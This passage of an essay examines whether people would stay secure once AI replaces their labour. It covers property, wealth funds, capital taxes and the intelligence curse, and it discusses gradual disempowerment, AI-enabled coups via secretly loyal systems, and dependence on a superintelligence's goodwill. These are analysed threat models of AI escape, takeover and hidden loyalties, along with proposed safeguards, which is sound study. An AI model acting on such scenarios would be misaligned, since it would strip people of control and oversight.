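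Uganda offers a similar test of Barnett's argument. In 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians, about 1% of the population, 90 days to leave. They ran much of the country's commerce, and many of the businesses that Amin's supporters took over soon failed. The value of trading with them did not protect their property, although a machine might calculate its interests better than Amin did.

Many owners who were too weak to defend their property by force have still kept it. Americans aged 70 and over hold roughly 30% of the country's household wealth. Norway's public fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, most of them in countries Norway could never threaten. Younger people respect the property of the old partly because they expect to be old themselves, and governments respect Norway's shares partly because they want foreigners to keep investing. Such protection has limits, as when Western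 governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

In these cases, owners were safest when more powerful people expected to need the same protection. They were in most danger when the law could single them out and someone powerful wanted what they had. While people still control the machines, a shareholder without a job is in a similar position to a pensioner. If AIs held power themselves, the shareholder's position would be closer to that of the Cherokee, because AIs could easily distinguish humans from themselves and would never expect to become human.

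AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owners can also lose their position without any theft. Jan Kulveit, who has co-authored work on gradual disempowerment, summarises the reasoning in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Fast technological change creates new forms of capital, nobody can simply buy a share of all of them, and AIs would know better than people which ones to hold. The human share of wealth could therefore shrink towards zero.

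British landowners had a similar experience. Piketty estimates that farmland fell from more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 to a few per cent today. Most landowning families who lost their dominance did so because factories, railways and cities came to be worth far more, not because anyone confiscated their fields, and few of their descendants starved. Millidge's argument is therefore better evidence that human owners would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods, provided food and energy stayed affordable.

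Index funds, which buy shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, are a partial answer to Millidge. Their owners don't have to guess which company will win, but they need the winners to sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell told Patel that this still leaves most of the market open to ordinary investors, and expected the leading AI companies to go public soon. Index funds would not help if the machines running the companies stopped paying dividends to human shareholders.

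### Ways of sharing the income from machines

Since many people own too little to live on, most proposals involve the state. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare them by how much control they give citizens over the capital and over the income from it. The table also compares how each scheme would be funded and how it could end. The fourth row covers an idea that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024, in which everybody would receive a share of computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

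| Scheme | Funding | Who controls the capital | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income: regular cash for everyone | Taxes, every year | Private owners, subject to laws that citizens vote for | A government cuts the payment |
| Public wealth fund | Shares or taxes at the start, then investment returns | The state or a board it appoints | A government cuts the dividend or spends the fund |
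| Personal capital accounts | The state buys or takes shares and hands them out | Each citizen, perhaps with limits on selling | The state seizes the accounts, the shares fail, or the owner sells |
| Shares in compute | AI companies or the state set capacity aside | Citizens choose its use, but operators run the machines | The operator cuts access, or the capacity loses its value |

Shares are less exposed to political decisions than government payments are, but the difference is smaller than Alex Imas suggests. He told Patel that he worried about people who relied on a government cheque, because so much would depend on who was in power, whereas someone who owned shares would be an ordinary shareholder whatever the government did. But Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary's government took over most of that country's in 2010. Taking property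 from millions of account holders is more visible than trimming a budget, and that visibility may deter some governments.

Alaska shows how easily a government can cut a public payment. The state has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut the payment from just over $2,000 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The fund and the dividend have both survived, but residents now argue about the dividend's size nearly every year.

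Somebody also has to choose the investments in personal accounts, and Patel asked what would happen if the government picked Anthropic and an unknown robotics company took its market. Imas added that accounts take years to build up, so they would not help a person who lost a job within six months. A share in compute would be riskier if it consisted of actual chips. At the 30% annual depreciation Trammell and Patel cite for graphics processors, $10,000 of hardware would be worth about $1,700 after five years.

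Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which citizens could physically switch off some of the machines, much as workers can strike. They acknowledge that building such switches into critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They also think pessimism about ordinary transfers may be excessive, since every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour it does not consider valuable.

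### Taxing capital

All of these schemes need money, and Trammell and Patel think only a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital would keep ownership from concentrating. They would especially tax large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend, so an inheritance tax would reduce saving less than other taxes on capital. Land can't move abroad or disappear when governments tax it, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the roughly 5% of income that those resources earn.

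Other capital can move, and faster growth would let it move sooner. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to act together, though they admit that countries that attract the machines may become too powerful for the others to punish.

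Albrecht argues that the tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 50% tax means machines have to earn 8% before tax. Investors build fewer machines until they are scarce enough to earn that much. With fewer machines, each worker produces and earns less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax shrinks the economy.

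This objection is serious while most people still live on wages, although those people would also receive what the tax raised. It becomes less serious as wages make up a smaller part of people's income. A flat tax on consumption would avoid much of the damage, because it takes the same share whether people spend their money now or later. Trammell and Patel agree that such a tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would be efficient in a fully automated economy, but it would not stop a few people from owning nearly everything. That concentration may be acceptable if the aim is only to keep everyone fed and housed.

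### A trial of cash payments

One of the largest American trials of regular cash payments ran from 2020 to 2023. In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported its effects on work. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. OpenAI and Altman were among the funders.

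People who got the larger payment were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, or roughly 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They still had considerably more money overall, and they spent more on housing, food and transport. Most people evidently do not stop working because of a modest payment.

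The trial could not show how people would live without wages, because most of the recipients and nearly everyone around them still earned wages. Nor could it show whether payments to every tenant would push up rents, because it paid only a thousand people spread over two states. The recipients also knew that the money would end after three years, which gave them a reason to stay employed. Donors funded the trial, so it did not test whether taxpayers would fund such payments. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, or around 13% of national output.

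### Proposals made in 2026

The most radical American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock into a public fund. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% dividend would at first pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. The official poverty line for a single American is about $16,000 a year, so the fund would have to be more than 15 times as large for people to live on the dividend alone. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so the public's control of the shares would depend on the same politicians who might one day cut the dividend.

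Altman has suggested a slower version, an annual tax of 2.5% of the value of large companies, paid in shares (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). If the public fund never sold its shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April without settling how to finance it, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that the company had discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

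Public ownership has support on both sides of American politics. President Trump spoke in June of making the public partners in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather give people a stake in advance than hand out cash later, according to Tom's Hardware. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

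Others would rely more on cash. Elon Musk wants the federal government to pay a "universal high income", and expects robots to produce so much that the payments won't cause inflation, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a basic income might become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

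Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. It recommends broader investment accounts, retraining grants and wage insurance at about 5% unemployment, and larger unemployment benefits at about 10%. It reserves basic income, wealth funds and shared equity for unprecedented unemployment, the case in which the company is least sure of the right answer. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research that includes trials of public policies.

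Waiting for unemployment to rise avoids spending trillions of dollars on a problem that may not arrive, but people could then be asking for help after losing the wages that gave them some bargaining power. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues for spreading ownership early for this reason. It says people who needed a basic income introduced late would have little power to keep it adequate or stable. A personal account opened this year would start small, but its owner would not have to campaign for it after losing a job.

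## Political protection when states no longer need their people's work

Public payments, property titles and courts are only as reliable as the government behind them. Governments have had practical reasons to look after the people they rule, because those people supply their money, officials and soldiers. Some political theorists and AI researchers think this dependence protects people at least as much as elections do. If so, machines that supplied the money and the force would weaken that protection even where everyone could still vote.

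### What people can withhold

In 1297 Edward I of England needed money for a war against France. Barons and clergy resisted his taxes, and the crown had to reconfirm Magna Carta and promise not to levy such taxes again without the kingdom's consent. Rulers have made many similar bargains since, granting rights and providing services in return for money, work and military service.

How much a ruler concedes depends on the alternatives. Conceding makes sense if the ruler loses less by it than by going without people's work or by replacing the workers. As an invented example, suppose a ruler collects 100 units a year, 90 of them from people's work, and a general strike would cut those 90 to 45.

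| Situation | Ruler's income | Loss from a strike | Cost of replacing the strikers | Most the ruler would concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 45 | Impossible | 45 |
| Machines bring in 900 more but can't do the strikers' jobs | 1,000 | 45 | Impossible | 45 |
| Machines could also do the strikers' jobs | 1,000 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Machines already do nearly all the work | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

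People lose most of their leverage when machines could replace them, which may happen while they all still have jobs. A ruler with an income of 1,000 units could then easily afford to concede 45, but would no longer have to. Restrepo's cap on wages works the same way, since the cost of a substitute limits what a worker can ask for. New income from machines does not weaken people by itself, even though the share of the ruler's income that they provide falls from 90% to 9%.

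Governments have replaced strikers before. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept most flights running.

Soldiers and police can refuse to obey. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the armed units waiting for them did not fire. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Non-violent campaigns succeeded about half the time and violent ones about a quarter of the time, and campaigns did much better when members of the security forces changed sides. If machines that always obeyed replaced soldiers and police, protesters could no longer hope for such refusals or defections.

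Evidence on taxes is more limited, but some of it is experimental. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or send in an assessment of the government. Taxing people evidently makes them demand more of the government, but the experiment doesn't show that the government responded to those demands.

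### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools and honest courts because they make taxpayers richer. AGI would be more like oil, because it would take huge amounts of capital to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and it would earn money without most people's work. Governments that relied on that money would have no financial reason to invest in people, and Drago and Laine expect them to stop.

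They use the argument to dispute the expectation that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Most parents would rather have a human teacher, but a school also needs funding. If education no longer produces taxable workers, the government loses one reason to fund it, and parents without wages can't pay the teacher themselves.

Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger than with oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and it has to prepare for the day the oil runs out or loses its value. They note that Saudi Arabia has tried to reform its treatment of women as it tries to diversify its economy. AI would not run out, and it could also do the work of soldiers and officials.

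Their premise that powerful organisations never act out of kindness is too strong. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain spent about 60 years suppressing the rest of the Atlantic trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that this cost about 1.8% of national income a year. Enslaved Africans paid Britain no taxes and could not threaten its government. But the campaign owed much to British citizens who sent Parliament hundreds of petitions, and Parliament had reasons to listen to them. People without leverage can benefit from the conscience of those who have it, but that would help little if nearly everybody lost their leverage at once.

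Drago and Laine also say that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues look like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of government revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75%. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. This warning sign is easy to track but unreliable by itself, because Norway shows it despite having avoided the curse.

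### What oil states show

Researchers can test part of the argument against decades of work on the politics of oil. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the field and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some types of corruption, and under certain conditions is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries. He did not find these effects for minerals in general. The Congo, Drago and Laine's main example of a country poor despite its resources, is therefore a weak illustration. Its resource wealth is mostly in metals, much of it still in the ground, and the country has been through two devastating wars.

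Haber and Menaldo (2011), by contrast, found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make a country more authoritarian. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they followed individual countries from 1800 to 2006, because comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark is misleading when the two differ in many ways besides oil. Dictatorships might also depend on oil because they failed to develop other industries.

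Andersen and Ross replied that such a long period hides an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry and received the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil has since made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Their reply is persuasive because oil money can free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if the ruler receives it. However, a researcher who chooses the dividing date after seeing the data is more likely to find a pattern by chance.

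AI would reduce a government's need for its people's taxes only if the government received much of the profit. If AI companies kept nearly all their profits, the government would still need its other taxpayers, and its people would have more to fear from the companies. If the government owned the companies or taxed them heavily, it would have money for public payments but, like an oil state, would rely less on taxes from its people.

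Most of this research examines whether dictatorships survive, not whether democracies fail. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This finding is encouraging for people in established democracies, but much less so for everyone else.

Norway is the best-known example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden explains that when Norway discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine accept that good government alone was enough in Norway, but doubt that many countries could copy it quickly.

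Norway shows that a state can receive enormous sums its people did not work for and still serve them. But Norway still needs its people's work. About 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians staff its ministries, police and army. Every other oil state has also needed human labour, so none of them shows how a state would treat its people if it didn't need their work.

Qatar comes closer to being a state that does not need its citizens' work. Citizens are only about an eighth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens live very well but have little say in how the country is run. The country cannot do without foreign workers as a group, but they have far fewer protections because an employer can send one home and hire another. Being needed evidently protects people only if they are hard to replace and able to act together.

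Rulers with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most of the population stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

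Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in Dhofar province that lasted until 1976. Drago and Laine raise three objections to relying on such threats. A frightened ruler still has no financial reason to invest in people, may return to repression later, and could use AI surveillance and drones to defeat a revolt before it became dangerous. Oman is evidence against the second objection, since its welfare state has outlasted the rebellion by half a century. The third is much harder to answer, because surveillance and drones could remove the kind of threat that made Oman's ruler generous.

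### Mass armies and the vote

Military technology has changed how many people a government needs. *The Intelligence Curse* describes an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots had good weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many infantry, after which power spread and economic inequality fell. Records from that period are too sparse to establish what caused these changes, but the modern version of the argument is easier to test.

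Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, compiled data on the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to carry its supplies by wagon or take food from the land it crossed, so an army of several million would soon have starved. Railways let states field up to a tenth of their population. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and shrank after about 1970, as countries developed cruise missiles and other precision weapons. Onorato and colleagues found no comparable growth after the French Revolution of 1789, which many historians credit with creating the mass army.

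Countries with more railway also mobilised more people, and those with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments planning for war took over existing railways but, with a few exceptions, didn't build longer ones. This makes it less likely that war planning explains the link between railways and mobilisation. They have no similar evidence for missiles, so the missile result is less secure.

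The study is about the size of armies and does not test whether soldiers gained the vote by serving. In some countries, the vote was extended during wartime conscription. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted men while giving the rich far more weight in elections, the Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army and no free elections, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war.

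The period after mass armies declined is more relevant to AI. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France in 2001, and neither took away anyone's vote. Economic concessions may have been less secure than voting rights. The mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with steeper taxes on the rich, but the top American income tax rate has since fallen from 70% in 1980 to 37%. This is consistent with governments having less need to ask ordinary people for sacrifices, though there are many other explanations.

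Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue, notably in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), that the rich extended the vote because they feared revolution. When the poor are organised and angry, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the threat has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise more credible because it gives the poor a say in later years too. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found support for this in Europe between 1820 and 1938, where countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries.

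Under this theory, if machines could put down any revolt, the rich would have no need to extend the vote, and people who already had it would need some way other than the threat of revolt to keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson also expect elites to resist democracy more when it costs them more. If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, nearly all taxes would fall on them, so they would have more reason than today's rich to want fewer people voting. This extends their model to conditions nobody has observed.

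### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how people could lose control without a rebellion or a coup. It distinguishes two ways people influence large institutions. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the institutions' need for human work and thought. A tyrant who holds no elections, for example, still has to avoid angering the police. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control may matter more, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a society without it.

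Their argument has six claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this | Good. People live longer and are richer than in the past, and institutions have also produced famine and genocide |
| Explicit and implicit control keep institutions in line | Good that both exist. Nobody has measured which matters more |
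| Institutions that rely less on people will serve them less well | Mixed, and indirect. It comes from oil states and armies that still needed people |
| Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Some, from media that compete for attention. Mostly conjecture for governments |
| Trouble in one institution spreads to others | Many historical cases, but no estimate of how often others correct it instead |
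| People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not survive | Conjecture |

In the cultural part of their account, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing for followers. Some harmful ideas spread, but an idea that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members don't have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AI systems could carry and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology would no longer need human followers to survive.

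Their example of a pattern that machines pass on is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little damage. The case shows that a pattern can pass between models through text, but people wrote and shared most of that text because they found Sydney interesting.

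Economic and political institutions affect each other, which makes the problem harder to correct. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying for rules that let it replace more, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing both law and public attitudes. State support for people who have lost their wages can solve the economic problem but give the state economic leverage over them, because they depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their taxes.

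Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are well off and may have excellent public services, low crime and regular elections, but machines make most decisions and people can no longer change society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, people can't reliably meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, because the state treats them as a nuisance or machines outbid them for scarce resources such as land and energy. The relative form is easier to believe because citizens of rich oil monarchies already live under a version of it. The absolute form would require a government or its machines to deny people even a small share of a very large output.

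This can happen even if no AI seeks power. A minister follows an AI adviser's suggestions because they are usually better, and a company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Each choice is reasonable, but together they produce a result that few people would have chosen.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that a faster loss of power would probably follow the gradual one. According to a summary of the interview, he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. In a separate overview, *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. That position is easier to defend than an estimate of 70–80%, because the later steps in the argument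 are largely conjecture.

### Whether people could keep their leverage

Voters can act while governments still need their work. In 1971, about two years after the first major oil discovery and long before most of the money arrived, Norway's parliament adopted principles for managing oil in the interest of the whole country. A country could similarly pass laws on public ownership, payments to citizens and human control of the army before machines can replace its workers.

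In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that people who make this kind of reply keep passing the hard part of the problem to another institution. Economists expect the state to redistribute income, and when he explains why the state might stop supporting people, he is told that culture and democracy will prevent it. Each answer is sensible, but all these institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time. This criticism is fair when someone relies on an institution without explaining what would keep it working. It doesn't show that all of them would fail, since a law passed now could keep influencing other institutions for a long time.

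Competition between countries is a more specific obstacle, though it is a greater danger to people's influence than to their food supply. Drago and Laine think that a state that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind one that didn't. But a basic income would take only a small part of the much larger output that machines could produce. A rival that let its own people starve would gain a slightly larger budget, which seems unlikely to decide a contest between great powers. Keeping humans in control could be a much greater disadvantage than feeding them. If armies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, as in Critch and Tsimerman's drone scenario, a state could not make up the difference with any subsidy it could afford.

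Institutions also outlast the bargains that created them. Universal suffrage survived the end of conscription, and rich democracies have been especially durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975.

Drago and Laine accept that institutions are slow to change, but argue that incentives shape them in the long run, as when farming societies became hierarchical and industrial ones gave people more freedom. Those changes took generations or longer, so the argument is a better guide to the next few centuries than to the lifetimes of people alive today, unless AI also makes political change much faster. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi that existing checks and balances evolved to work at human speeds and may not carry over to large AI workforces.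 A court is a weak check if it takes two years to rule on an illegal order that an agency can carry out in an afternoon.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the biggest reason for hope is AI that really serves its users. An assistant that read every bill and warned people when one threatened their interests would make citizens far better informed. But he says this might not be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to allow assistants that would help people organise against the government, leaving officials with fully loyal AI and everyone else with a restricted version.

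Kulveit adds that the most capable systems will probably come from a powerful company or government, which will decide whose interests they serve. Open models that people can run on their own computers would help with this problem, but they would also help the criminals and killers people need protection from. Nor can an assistant replace lost bargaining power, since it could tell a tenant exactly how to petition the government and the government could still ignore the petition.

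Perhaps the most natural objection is that welfare states already support people who can't work. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* asked why, if institutions care only about useful people, they haven't already abandoned everyone too old, ill or disabled to work. Another reader answered that people who work care about their relatives, and a further reason is that pensioners vote.

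The Nazi killing of disabled people supports that answer. In 1940 and 1941 the government killed about 70,000 of them in gas chambers. Relatives and clergy, whom the regime needed during the war, protested. Their protests helped lead Hitler to officially halt the programme in August 1941, but staff went on killing disabled people by starvation and drugs, so the protests fell far short of protecting the patients.

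Support for people who don't work seems to depend less on democracy than one might expect. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) found that democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and populations spent similar amounts on pensions and education. They differed much more in their use of torture, executions and censorship. This suggests that people who lost their political leverage might keep their income while losing much of their freedom and personal safety. But the dictatorships in the study still needed workers, and may have paid pensions partly because those workers had elderly parents to support. States that no longer needed workers would not have that reason.

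Public payments could also make politics more hostile. Duvenaud expects that people whose only income came from the state would have to campaign constantly for their group's share, since they would have no other way to get ahead. Rulers who needed little from citizens would then have a reason to see them as a source of trouble.

### Seizing a state run by machines

Somebody could also take control of a state all at once. Plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, both during a coup and after it. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops. Civil servants refused to carry out the plotters' orders, the central bank refused to give them money, workers began a general strike, and the coup collapsed within five days.

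Plotters also have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, so they often rush to a radio or television station. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people can check such an announcement today by calling soldiers they know. If a few people with administrator access controlled an army of machines, they would have no soldiers to persuade, and the public would have none to call. A general strike would not have stopped Kapp if machines had run the trains, the power stations and the ministries.

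In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could insist on military AI that obeys him personally, a developer could sell the state systems that secretly obey the developer, or a small group could have sole access to the most capable models. No one has seized a country in any of these ways, and no army can yet operate without human soldiers.

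Machines could also make a coup harder. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear for his family, but an AI trained to refuse such orders would refuse in every unit at once. This would protect people only if no small group could retrain the AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI follow the law instead of any individual's wishes, that independent experts check it for hidden loyalties, and that no single office control all of it. An army could also keep enough human soldiers, with their own weapons and communications, to make the outcome of a takeover uncertain. Human soldiers would cost more than machines and react more slowly, so a government that felt threatened by a neighbour would be tempted to do without them.

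## Whether depending on a stronger power's goodwill is security

People who could no longer outfight machines, earn wages or put pressure on a government might still live very well if whoever held power was kind. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be an acceptable way to live. They disagree partly about safety and partly about freedom, and a person can have either without the other.

### Domination

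In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that people might never regain control once computers had it, and would then survive "at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Many of the researchers who worry about this prospect have concentrated on making the machines kind. The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that kindness would not be enough. His argument relies on the political theorist Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it meets three conditions:

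1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit calls interference arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests of those affected, as those people understand them. The conditions can be met without any interference. Suppose an AI controls a town's food and electricity, and for fifty years it lets the residents do as they please. On the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the residents are free because nobody stops them. Pettit would say they are unfree, because they can do as they please only while the AI allows it.

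Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only for people's benefit, because nothing would force it to do so. In Pettit's theory, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively contest its decisions. A democratic government has to give reasons for its decisions and back down when citizens reject those reasons, because they could overthrow it. A superintelligent AI might consult people and listen carefully, but nobody could stop it from ignoring them.

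Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test", in which free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would try to guess its wishes and avoid annoying it, as many employees do with an unpredictable boss. But people who don't notice that they are dominated can still pass the test, as a dog does when it looks happily at an owner who could have it put down.

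### Pets, children, citizens and harmless machines

Pets are a good test of how safe it is to depend on a stronger power's kindness. American shelters killed about 607,000 cats and dogs in 2024, many of them strays, according to the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity. Americans keep more than 160 million cats and dogs, so most pets are fairly safe. But in the early 1970s, soon after Minsky's remark, shelters killed more than ten million a year, from a much smaller population. Pets became safer because people changed their attitudes and sterilised more animals. The pets had no part in these changes and could do nothing to stop people from reversing them.

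Young children depend on their parents just as completely, and parents' love for their children is among the strongest kinds of love. Yet babies under one have usually had the highest homicide rate of any age group in England and Wales, and the suspect is most often a parent. Doctors and teachers therefore watch for signs of abuse, and courts can take a child away. Children also outgrow their parents' power over them, but people would not outgrow a superintelligence's power, and no court could remove them from its care.

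Pettit doesn't consider the citizens of a well-run democracy dominated, even though the state is strong enough to crush any one of them. A judge can free someone the police are holding unlawfully, and voters can dismiss the government. These protections work because officials have to obey courts and voters. If machines staffed the army and the ministries, citizens might keep all their legal rights and still be less free by Pettit's standard, even if nobody ever mistreated them.

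The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI whose design makes it impossible for it to want to do harm. He allows that people might remain free in that case. A bridge can kill the people crossing it, but it doesn't dominate them, because it has no will that could turn against them. In his view, an AI that could want to do harm but never does would still have people at its mercy.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that an AI with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what is good for people. People would then have no master but would still be in danger. And if a company could rewrite the AI's motives, people would be at the company's mercy.

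### Unfree is not the same as unsafe

Sparrow's argument is persuasive about freedom, but it does not show that people would be in danger. Safety depends on how likely harm is, not on who could inflict it. Someone whose all-powerful guardian has one chance in a million of ever hurting them is dominated, and so unfree, because the guardian could hurt them, but they are still very safe. People can also be free and in considerable danger, like a sailor crossing the Atlantic alone. Sparrow himself accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat and not a promise.

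Domination does affect safety indirectly, because it leaves people with no remedy if the goodwill ends. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, described how Sophia Auld, the wife of the man he was sent to serve, began teaching him to read. Her husband told her to stop, and she eventually opposed Douglass's learning to read more fiercely than her husband did. Douglass had done nothing to cause the change and had no way to reverse it. An AI's goodwill could change similarly if its owner retrained or sold it.

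UNDP's definition of human security includes protection from sudden disruptions. A kind superintelligence could provide food, health care and safety from crime better than any government has, but people's security would still depend on how long its kindness was likely to last. They would also lack much of what UNDP calls political security, because the AI could withdraw their basic rights at will.

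### Bull on mercy

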